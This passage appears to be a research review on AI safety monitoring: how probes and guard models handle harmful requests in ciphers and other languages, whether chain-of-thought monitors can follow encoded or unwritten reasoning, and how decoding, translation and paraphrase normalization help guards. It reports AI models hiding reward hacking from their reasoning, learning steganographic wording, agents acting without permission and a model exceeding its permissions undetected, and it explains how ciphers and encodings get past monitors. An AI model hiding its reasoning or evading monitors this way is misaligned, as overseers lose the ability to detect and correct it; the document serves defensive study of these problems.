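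The two mixed sets are better evidence. OmniGuard scored 76.7% and 75.1% on them, averaged over all 73 languages and ciphers, while flagging everything would score about 50%. So OmniGuard separates harmful from harmless text on average, but Verma and colleagues do not report these two results for ciphers alone.

OmniGuard's reported accuracy could be fairly high in a language or cipher where Llama 3.3 was near chance at telling positive sentences from negative ones. A classifier that tends to flag text could produce this result without recovering any of the text's meaning.

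The natural-language results suggest that languages share safety features, but unevenly. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, broke down the activations of three chat models into features and looked for those that predicted harmful answers or the language of the prompt. The eight languages tested shared safety features most in the models' middle layers, but the safety signals were strongest in the late layers. In those late layers, the representations of safety and language overlapped in Llama and Qwen but were largely separate in Gemma. Changing a safety feature in Llama or Qwen could also make the answer less fluent or switch its language. A probe or correction that works in one model may therefore not work in another, or even in a different layer of the same model.

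### How much probes read beyond the words

A probe that works in English may itself depend on vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on new datasets. Drops that large suggest the probes had learned superficial patterns in their training data.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how much probes add by comparing them with a classifier that used only short sequences of letters from the prompt. On XSTest, the text classifier ranked 73% of pairs correctly, while probes on four models ranked between 88% and 93% correctly. Tsatsos tested the probes only on types of prompt that were not in their training data, which may be one reason their scores are lower than Balani and Panda's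 English scores.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was 15 to 20 percentage points on XSTest but ranged from 3 to 20 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts, at most 3% of ordinary instructions, and 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They therefore detect something beyond the words, but they also respond partly to the appearance of harm.

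Their thresholds did not transfer between the two collections either. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. Aziz and colleagues found a similar downward shift in low-resource languages, but here the language did not change.

The most impressive results with ciphers come from models that have learned the cipher. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data. A customer could teach the model a cipher this way and then send it harmful requests in that cipher. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested monitors on such requests. The monitors read prompts sent to the fine-tuned model, not the customer's training files.

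Probes on the fine-tuned model's activations caught between 97% and 100% of the harmful requests in each of seven ciphers. The probes hadn't been trained on three of these ciphers, one of which came from a family that was also missing from their training. OpenAI's moderation service, which received only the text, caught almost none. A Claude model told to reject encrypted messages caught everything in the five ciphers that look encrypted, but only 46% and 81% in the two that look like lines of poetry, so it was relying at least partly on how the text looked.

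The probes may have done something similar. The test contained no harmless requests in cipher, because the researchers did not define a legitimate use for a model fine-tuned for harm. A probe that detected only that the model was processing a cipher would have scored just as well. Such a probe might be enough for a company that wants to block all ciphers, but the test doesn't show that the probes recognised harm.

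A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, even though the models being probed could answer requests written in them. Adding one family of ciphers to the probe's training data improved it greatly. If the improved probe did recognise harm, the plain-text probe had missed content that the model could use. That would support treating the ciphers in Zhang and colleagues' study of guards as unmeasured.

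The researchers also found at least 100 separate directions in the activations that each identified the harmful requests perfectly. This complicates the causal test that Zhang and colleagues propose. If someone removed one direction from a guard and its verdict stayed the same, the guard could still be using the same information from another direction.

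## Can monitors follow an AI system's reasoning when it takes an unusual form?

Monitors can mostly follow reasoning that takes an unusual form, because models still reason badly in forms that a capable monitor cannot read. By the end of 2026, the more serious problem was reasoning that models never write down, which no text monitor can catch.

### Why monitors read reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. Developers have other models read this text because it can reveal a plan before an agent acts. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging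 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They call it arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability, in its *Technical primer* (2026), as the degree to which we can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), the OpenAI paper behind many current tests, measures it as

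recall × (1 − false positive rate).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.81.

A model writes its reasoning directly in the unusual form, so there is no plain original to compare it with. Researchers therefore can't count how often a monitor's verdict changes between plain and disguised versions, and they need another way to find out what the reasoning means. The model also has to solve the problem in the unusual form, whereas it only has to be able to read a request that a user has encoded.

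Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408", write the same steps in Base64, or do the calculation internally and write only "408". A monitor that can decode Base64 can follow the encoded steps, but it has no steps to read if the model writes only the answer.

Davies and Bearman list three conditions for monitoring to work, which can fail separately: the model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, and the text must match the computation that the model performed. The first version of their paper proposed measuring readability by the share of the text in human language, but the updated version uses a score for how easily a person can follow the reasoning. The change makes sense because a text can consist entirely of English words and still be impossible to follow.

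### Reasoning in ciphers

Guo and colleagues, in *All Code, No Thought* (2025), tested whether models can reason in cipher. They taught each model a cipher, through further training or a few examples, and had it solve maths problems with its working in that cipher. The ciphered working helps only if the model does better with it than when answering directly, without any working. In an invented example, if a model solved 40% of problems directly, 80% with plain working and 41% with ciphered working, the ciphered working would have contributed almost nothing.

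According to Guo's summary of the study, reasoning in cipher improved the models' performance only when the cipher was very simple. The models could translate somewhat harder ciphers into English, but reasoning in them did no better than answering directly, so models evidently find it easier to read a cipher than to reason in it.

Models tended to reason better in ciphers that are more common in the text they learn from. Even the most advanced models in the study struggled with lesser-known ciphers, but they reasoned accurately in rot13, a well-known cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. Training on more ciphered examples improved performance only slowly.

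These results are encouraging for monitoring when the monitor is about as capable as the model it reads. Such a monitor can probably translate any cipher that the model can reason in. A small guard model might still fail, as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did with harmful requests in cipher.

*Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* describes a related experiment in which models had to reason under unusual format constraints. The models did better with constrained reasoning than with no reasoning, but the paper reports little evidence that they were putting their real reasoning into the constrained text. It suggests, as a best guess, that meeting the constraint competes with solving the problem, and that stranger constraints compete more. If so, some odd-looking reasoning has no hidden meaning for a monitor to recover.

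*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) draws a similar contrast for steganography, the practice of hiding information in ordinary-looking text. Models learn to hide a message more easily than they learn to reason in hidden form.

These results do not rule out every encoding, and Guo notes that others may suit language models better than ciphers designed by people. Maths accuracy is only one measure of reasoning, and the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than those in the study.

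### How training can separate wording from content

A model may also develop unusual wording because its training rewards it. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, penalised models for using particular expressions in their reasoning on tasks that included tracking coin flips and doing arithmetic. The models switched to other expressions and kept solving the problems in the same way. They also replaced related expressions that had not appeared in training.

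To check whether the substitutes still mattered, the researchers overwrote them with fixed ones, and accuracy fell to near chance. The reasoning was therefore still in the text, but in different words from those the penalty targeted, so a monitor that searched for the targeted words would have missed it. The experiment used simple tasks and a deliberate penalty, so it shows that such encoding can arise but not that it is common.

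Google DeepMind reported a related effect in a small training run, separate from its released models, that put direct training pressure on the model's reasoning text. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Researchers looked for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61% (both relative changes). The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

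The model may have used fewer hacking-related terms because it described the hack in other words, as in the study by Skaf and colleagues, or because it stopped writing about the hack. The rise in unmentioned hacks suggests the second explanation, but a reader who missed a reworded admission would also have counted that hack as unmentioned.

Developers can apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some models' reasoning during training, investigated, and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. Redwood Research reviewed the investigation, and its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

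Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on the answer can change the reasoning too. The paper identifies a further cause, a reward that does not match what the developers want.

Training can also work in the other direction. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe a method that rewards reasoning R for being informative about the model's own output Y. The measure is mutual information,

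I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | R) is what remains after reading the reasoning. They tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through further training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. This result matters more than the rise in information itself, because in principle an encoded text could be just as informative as a plain one.

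### The paraphrase test

If reasoning looks like ordinary English, a researcher can test for hidden content by having a separate model paraphrase it and the original model continue from the paraphrase. If the original model still reaches its answer, the meaning of the reasoning was enough to produce it; otherwise, the exact wording may have held information that the paraphrase removed.

It also helps to run the model with no written reasoning, because a model that had already worked out the answer internally would pass the paraphrase test whatever the text contained.

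| With no reasoning | With reworded reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The model did not need the text |
| Wrong | Correct | The meaning of the text was enough |
| Wrong | Wrong | The exact wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost something |

Paraphrasing can lower accuracy through ordinary mistakes. A paraphrase that changes one number in a calculation will spoil the answer even if the reasoning contains no hidden code. Researchers can check for this by paraphrasing reasoning they have no cause to suspect and measuring how much accuracy falls.

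Anthropic used a more elaborate version of the test in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes the method, which Roger proposed in 2025:

1. Collect reasoning that led the trained model to correct answers.
2. Have a separate model paraphrase it.
3. Train one copy of the original base model on the collected reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
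4. Compare the two copies' accuracy.

If the copy trained on the paraphrases does worse, the original wording probably held something useful that rewording destroyed. If the copies do equally well, either there was no code or the code survived the paraphrase. The paper argues that a language model's paraphrases cannot reliably remove every kind of hidden signal, so equal scores are weak evidence that reasoning is free of codes. For example, rewording may keep a text's structure, and information held there could survive.

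*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) measured how much hidden information remained after a paraphrase. Models of the time were hard to train to encode their reasoning, so the researchers built the strongest hiding schemes they could and tested paraphrasing against those. A paraphrase does not have to remove all the hidden information, because if little enough survives in each passage, rewording at several points in a long chain of thought could leave too little for a model to reason with.

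Developers could also paraphrase a model's reasoning throughout training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that this would push the model to reason in language the paraphraser can reword correctly, because garbled steps would make the model less accurate. But the model might instead learn a code that survives that paraphraser. The paper therefore proposes using a very different paraphraser after training, in the hope that the code would not survive both.

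### Reasoning that is never written down

The latest tests suggest that models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on December 2, 2026. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

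A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models that AISI had tested earlier reached problems of about 6 minutes. (These are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the models took.)

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, without being told to.

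OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, looks for the causes of both trends. The ability to reason without writing improved as models' perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For n tokens, it is

exp( −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers lower perplexity on purpose, since better prediction generally makes a more capable model. The loss of monitorability is therefore partly a side effect of ordinary progress, and draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link.

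Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can compute more before it writes anything. Media reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The extra computation may not show in the length of the written reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared small looped models at four and eight loops and found that the models wrote about the same amount on most tasks.

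The evidence on control over reasoning text is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought and that further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. The November study found that reinforcement learning, a common form of that further training, and training on text written by other models can both make them better at it. The effect may depend on what the training rewards and which texts it uses. Newer models also don't always have more control. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still scores higher than all current ones, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

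A model's control over its reasoning text is also an imperfect guide to whether a monitor will catch anything. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitoring success across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on both the kind of control and the monitoring task. OpenAI likewise calls its two measures imperfect proxies, though it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

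More direct measurements support that expectation. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors but that its reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". So a model can become harder to monitor while still reasoning in plain language, and in that case a monitor better at reading ciphers would not help.

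Harder tasks may still force a model to write down its steps, and AISI considers monitoring most useful where misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is difficult to conceal. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that written steps do not guarantee successful monitoring. It distinguishes the steps a model took from its reasons for giving an answer. For example, a model might have to write out a long calculation without having to state why it prefers one result.

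Monitors that read only actions do not yet make up for the loss. In AISI's weakest simulated test environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to exceed its permissions succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected successes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all cases that required the most complex actions.

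## Does turning text back into plain language before classification help?

Turning text back into plain language before classification helps a great deal when a program can reverse the change exactly, as with Base64. The benefit is smaller when a model has to translate or reword the text, because the model may lose or soften the harmful content the monitor is meant to detect.

Normalization converts text to a standard plain form before a monitor classifies it. It suits guards like Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which caught nearly all harmful requests in plain English but almost none in cipher.

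### The steps

A full normalization program would work like this:

1. Standardize the characters. Delete invisible ones, and replace full-width letters and lookalikes from other alphabets with ordinary letters.
2. Look for known encodings, such as Base64, and decode them.
3. Repeat the first two steps until a full pass changes nothing.
4. Translate the result into the language the monitor handles best, usually English.
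5. Optionally, have a language model reword the text in a plain style.
6. Classify both the original and the normalized text, and flag the item if the monitor flags either.

Suppose someone writes "at nine" in Base64 and then URL-encodes the result, which gives YXQgbmluZQ%3D%3D. The first pass turns each %3D into an equals sign, the second decodes the Base64, and the third changes nothing, so the program stops. A program that tried each encoding only once, in the wrong order, could stop before recovering "at nine".

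The program also has to reject false decodings. The word "shop" is valid Base64, but it decodes to three meaningless bytes. A program that applied Rot13 on every pass would never finish, because applying it twice restores the original text. A sensible rule is to keep a decoded version only if it looks more like language than the text before it.

| Step | What it can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
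| Standardize characters | Invisible characters, full-width letters, lookalikes | Missing accents, or spellings with several possible readings |
| Decode | Base64, web-address encoding, simple letter shifts | Encodings that the program doesn't know |
| Repeat | Several known encodings on top of each other | A stack that includes an unknown encoding |
| Translate | Other languages and mixtures of languages | Slang and cultural references that the translator misreads |
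| Reword | Ornate style, emotional tone, meaningless added text | Irony, and harmful details that the model leaves out |

None of these steps can recover content that someone has split across several messages. For that, the monitor needs to see the whole conversation.

Even the first step, converting characters to a standard form, can destroy information. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which detects AI-written text, converts lookalike letters with a special table because standard character conversion treats them as different letters. It also removes accents, which rarely matters in English but would turn the Polish word "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard).

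This is one reason to classify the original text as well. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that decodes seven encodings and then checks four versions of each text, including the original.

Monitors for agents can normalize commands in a similar way. *AgentTrust* rewrites shell commands before checking them, for example by replacing a variable with its value. It never runs any part of a command to do this, because running it could cause the damage that the monitor should prevent.

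### Paraphrase defences of 2023 and 2024

Early versions of this idea protected the answering model rather than a monitor. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested paraphrasing against a jailbreak that adds a string of apparently random text to a harmful request. ChatGPT paraphrased each request before the answering model received it and usually dropped the added string.

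| Answering model | Attack success with the added string | After paraphrasing | Plain request, no string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing brought Vicuna and Guanaco back to about their normal behaviour. It barely helped Alpaca, which answered nearly all harmful requests even when they were plainly worded. Similarly, turning text back into plain language cannot help a monitor recognise harm that it would miss in plain text.

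Paraphrasing also worsened the models' answers to ordinary requests by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. One likely reason is that ChatGPT occasionally answered a request instead of paraphrasing it.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that works from the model's answer, which an attacker controls less directly than the request. A second model infers from the answer a request that could have produced it. The answering model then receives the inferred request, and if it refuses, the system withholds the original answer. The paper calls this "backtranslation", although it doesn't involve translating between languages.

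Guessing the request protected Vicuna against one kind of automatically generated jailbreak 96% of the time, compared with 30% for paraphrasing and 4% for no defence. Against another kind of attack that could adapt to the defence, guessing the request worked 56% of the time and paraphrasing 4%. However, the test used only 50 harmful requests, and a defence counted as failing only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the maximum harm score of 10, so an answer that scored 9 counted as a success.

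The method can also cause false alarms. The second model has instructions to guess the most harmful request that fits the answer, so a harmless answer may lead to a harmful guess. To catch bad guesses, Wang and colleagues calculate how likely the answering model would be to give the original answer O to the guessed request S′:

l = (1/N) Σ ln P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the first N tokens of the answer. If l is below a chosen threshold, the guess doesn't fit the answer and the system ignores it. This check requires access to the answering model's probabilities, which outside users of a commercial model may not have.

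### Decoding first

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, put a decoding program in front of Llama Guard 3. The program first tries to decode text as Base64. If that fails, it runs a language detector and sends any Zulu text to Google Translate. It shifts the letters of any other text through the alphabet until the detector identifies English. They also gave Llama Guard a small amount of extra training on jailbreaks.

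The test applied ten kinds of jailbreak to 1,879 harmful prompts. The table shows recall for the three kinds that the program can decode or translate.

| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Shifted alphabet | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

These gains combine the effects of decoding and training. Across all ten kinds of jailbreak, Llama Guard alone caught 57.7% of the prompts. Adding only the decoder raised this to 76.2%, adding only the training raised it to 92.3%, and adding both raised it to 94.1%.

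Decoding can look almost unnecessary once a guard has had the training, because the decoder was built for only three of the ten jailbreaks. If it had no effect on the other seven, it raised average recall on those three from about 13% to about 75% without any training. Llama Guard caught 82% of the same harmful prompts in plain English, so decoding would have recovered most of the recall lost to the disguises.

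The training result is harder to interpret, because every training example was a jailbreak labelled "unsafe". The same ten kinds of jailbreak appeared in the training and test data, often with the same underlying prompts. Llama Guard could therefore have learned to flag any text in Base64. The test would not have revealed this, because all 2,000 harmless prompts were in plain English.

On those harmless prompts, the false positive rate rose from 0.13% for Llama Guard to 1.12% for the full system. The published scores imply that decoding alone left the rate at about 0.1%, so nearly all of the increase came with the training.

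Repeating the steps matters because a text can be both translated and encoded. The program doesn't look for Zulu after decoding Base64, so Zulu text in Base64 would reach Llama Guard still in Zulu. The program translates only Zulu, so it would check an ordinary French message for a shifted alphabet. Yang, Fu and colleagues did not measure how often harmless encoded or foreign-language text causes false alarms.

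*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested decoding with a much smaller monitor, a simple classifier that works on a numerical summary of each prompt. The classifier caught 7 of 100 harmful Base64 prompts without decoding and all 100 with it. However, the decoder also adds the word "DECODED" to the text, and the test included no harmless Base64, so the marker may have contributed to the perfect score.

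Decoding did not help the classifier detect another type of jailbreak, which places a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template. The classifier missed all 60 of these at its normal threshold. It caught them all at a much lower threshold, reportedly without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. But its reported precision implies that it flagged about 5% of harmless prompts even at the normal threshold. These results are hard to reconcile, so the lower threshold needs another test.

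### Repairing altered characters

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested the first step of normalization on its own. They altered 520 Polish prompts in six ways and counted how often their classifier's labels changed, with and without a program that repairs the characters.

| Alteration | Labels changed, no repair | Labels changed, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated characters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
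| Several alterations together | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Spaces between letters | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Digits and symbols in place of letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Lookalike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The repair program cut the average flip rate from 8.7% to 3.0%. It completely reversed the lookalike letters, because each one has a known replacement. It deliberately did not restore missing accents, because a program cannot always determine which word the writer meant. When alterations were combined, nearly two thirds of the changed labels stayed changed after repair.

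Górski and colleagues call the experiment "a partly closed loop" because they wrote both the alterations and the program that reverses them. Nearly all the prompts were harmful, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms.

A fairer test would finish the repair program before choosing the alterations. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) did this with a similar program, designed using four known families of attack. Its developers recorded a digital fingerprint of the code before they had any results on new attacks, so that nobody could change it unnoticed. Even on two of the families it was designed for, the program only reduced attack success from 17.5% to 12.0% on one version of the target model. The paper's subtitle, "Sanitisers Miss Unseen Generalisations", summarises its finding on new attacks.

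### Translating first

In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a monitor that translates text into English before judging it. A language detector sends English text straight to a safety model with 3 billion parameters. Other text goes first to a translation model, which the researchers had extended from about 50 languages to 132. If a message mixes languages, the system splits it and translates the parts separately.

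To test X-Guard, the researchers translated 500 chatbot answers into the 132 languages. X-Guard classified 97.2% of the English answers correctly, but only 70.4% across all the languages. The next table compares it with the larger Llama Guard 3, which classifies text in each language directly.

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
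| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard did better than Llama Guard in Hindi and Thai, where Llama Guard was weakest, and worse in French and Spanish, where Llama Guard was strongest apart from English. This suggests that translation is most useful when the monitor handles a language poorly. But the two systems use different safety models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of translation. Putting X-Guard's translator in front of Llama Guard would be a cleaner test.

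Most of X-Guard's drop in performance outside English probably comes from language detection and translation, since the safety model judges the same answers well in English. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. Even after training, the translations needed an average of more than three word edits for every word in the correct version, which is possible only if the translator sometimes produces far too much text.

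A bad translation can still lead to the right verdict. One published example is a question in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, about how to burn down a local government building. The translation adds references to the Gaza Strip and relocating an office, but it also mentions deliberately damaging a building, so the safety model flags it. The same kind of error could add a threat to a harmless message.

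X-Guard was more useful for messages that mixed languages. On 100 such messages in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese, half of them harmless, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama Guard.

The test may overstate X-Guard's performance, because Google's translation service produced the foreign-language texts for both training and testing. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their system has trouble with native slang and with harm specific to a culture. A panel of models also supplied the safety labels, and no human checked them.

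### How catches and false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor receives 100 disguised harmful texts. The normalization program recovers 80 of them, and the monitor flags 90% of those, or 72. The monitor also checks the originals, and this direct check catches 8 of the 20 texts that the program could not recover. The total is 80. In general, if the program recovers a share q of the texts, the monitor flags a share r of the recovered ones, and the direct check catches a share d of the rest, then

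recall = q·r + (1 − q)·d.

(This leaves out any recovered texts that the monitor flags only in their original form, which would raise the total a little.)

The direct check can also raise false alarms. Suppose the 100 harmful texts arrive among 99,900 harmless ones, and each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. One check alone produces 999 false alarms. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, at least one flags 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless texts, or about 1,988. Adding the direct check therefore catches 8 more harmful texts and raises about 989 more false alarms.

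The checks will rarely be independent, though, because a decoding program leaves most ordinary text unchanged, and a monitor with stable verdicts will classify identical texts the same way. If the program changes 5% of the harmless texts, and the checks are independent on those, the second check adds only about 49 false alarms.

| Checks | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
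|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized text only | 72 | 999 | 6.7% |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 80 | 1,988 | 3.9% |
| Both, where 5% of harmless texts change | 80 | 1,048 | 7.1% |

Decoding is also preferable to rewording where possible, because rewording changes almost every harmless text and each change could make the monitor flag a text it would otherwise have passed.

Most flags are wrong in all three rows because harmful texts are so rare. The same can happen in real traffic. Górski and colleagues cite a precision of 11.4% for a small version of Qwen3Guard on messages from Polish users, only a few percent of which were harmful. In their own tests, Qwen3Guard scored 98.5% on a set in which every prompt was harmful. A normalization system that does very well on a set of jailbreaks could therefore be impractical for a public chatbot.

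### Unknown ciphers and harmless code

A program cannot decode a cipher that nobody has taught it, but users often explain the cipher to the answering model in the conversation. Anthropic's first paper on its classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a method that uses these explanations when scoring answers. One model reads the user's prompt and writes instructions for decoding the answer, including a full substitution table if the user invented one. Another model then follows the instructions to decode the answer. This would not work if a customer had already taught the answering model a cipher through fine-tuning, because the conversation would contain no explanation.

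A system can also ask a person about text it cannot read. *ClawGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents, scores how heavily disguised a shell command is. The agent needs the user's approval to run any command with a medium or high score, even if the monitor has no rule for that disguise.

Blocking everything that looks encoded would also block harmless work. Web pages store images in Base64, for example, and web addresses use %20 for a space. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) therefore pairs harmful uses of each disguise with harmless ones. Its harmless examples include a request to decode "Hello World" from Base64 and the order number A7B3D, which a program that turns digits back into letters could read as "ATBED". To avoid such errors, the repair program in Baszta leaves numbers, web addresses and email addresses unchanged. *HaloGuard 1.0* also applies the same disguises to harmful and harmless texts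 in its training data.

Tests on harmless text can reveal problems that tests on attacks do not. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) used 50 harmless texts to test a scanner for AI agents that make payments. The scanner wrongly flagged six of them: two policy texts in Hebrew, two texts with code and two tutorials with numbered steps. It could handle lookalike letters and invisible characters, but it needed separate decoders for Base64 and web-address encoding.

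### Delay and cost

Decoding takes very little time. In Reflex-Guard, all preprocessing added less than 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 35 milliseconds for the numerical summary the classifier needs. Translation and rewording take longer because they require another model to produce text. Guessing the request from an answer requires two extra steps, although Wang and colleagues point out that the second answer can stop as soon as it is clear whether the model is refusing.

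A system can save time by translating only text that a detector flags as foreign-language, and by skipping the second check when normalization has changed nothing. Delay is harder to avoid when a monitor judges an answer while the model is still writing it. It can decode Base64 a few characters at a time, but it usually has to wait for most of a sentence before translating.

Translating text before classification can also compromise privacy. Yang, Fu and colleagues designed DecipherGuard for companies that need to keep customers' messages on their own computers, but their prototype sends Zulu text to Google for translation. They recommend replacing Google's service with a translation model that companies run themselves.

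### What rewording removes

Rewording a request can remove a misleading tone. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in 11 styles, such as fearful or polite, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite them neutrally before 16 answering models received them. On requests from HarmBench, the average attack success rate rose from 10% for the originals to 36% for the styled versions, then fell to 11% for the neutral ones.

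On requests from another collection, JailbreakHub, the same three averages were 32%, 49% and 6%. The neutral versions succeeded much less often than the originals, so GPT-4.1 must have removed more than the added style. It may have stripped out jailbreak techniques already in the originals, or made the requests themselves milder.

Either change protects an answering model, because a milder request is less likely to produce a harmful answer. For a monitor, the second change would be a serious failure, because the monitor may pass a softened version of a harmful answer while the user still receives the original.

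Language models do soften text in this way even when not told to. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 sentences with slurs and other sensitive expressions and asked GPT-4o-mini only to paraphrase each one, three times. Ten language experts then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which were which, on a scale from formal to informal to derogatory to taboo.

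After paraphrasing, only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo, and 51.6% had become informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or formal. The change went mostly one way, since 87.1% of the formal sentences stayed formal. Random disagreement between the experts would not explain this pattern.

Refusals would not have warned anyone about the problem. GPT-4o-mini refused only 232 of 70,041 times, so it nearly always returned a normal-looking paraphrase.

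The experiment did not include a monitor, and softer language does not always mean less harm. Removing the swearing from instructions for a poison leaves them just as dangerous. But a slur is often the main evidence that a sentence is hateful, and a paraphrase that replaces it with "individual" may leave nothing for a monitor to flag.

Automatic checks may miss how much force a sentence loses when it is paraphrased. The experts found that paraphrasing moved taboo sentences down by an average of 1.7 levels on the four-level scale. Ferrara and colleagues also had six small language models rate the sentences, and the drop was less than one level in the ratings from three of them. The models often misrated individual sentences too, so they would be unreliable for checking whether a paraphrase had kept its force.

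Irony can also make a plain-language rewrite look more harmful than the original. A plain summary of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* says that poor families should sell their children as food, and a monitor might flag it if it couldn't see the satirical original. The rewriter may also turn a veiled threat, such as "it would be a shame if something happened to your shop", into an expression of concern. A rewritten poem can look more or less harmful than the original if the rewriter takes a metaphor literally or leaves it out.

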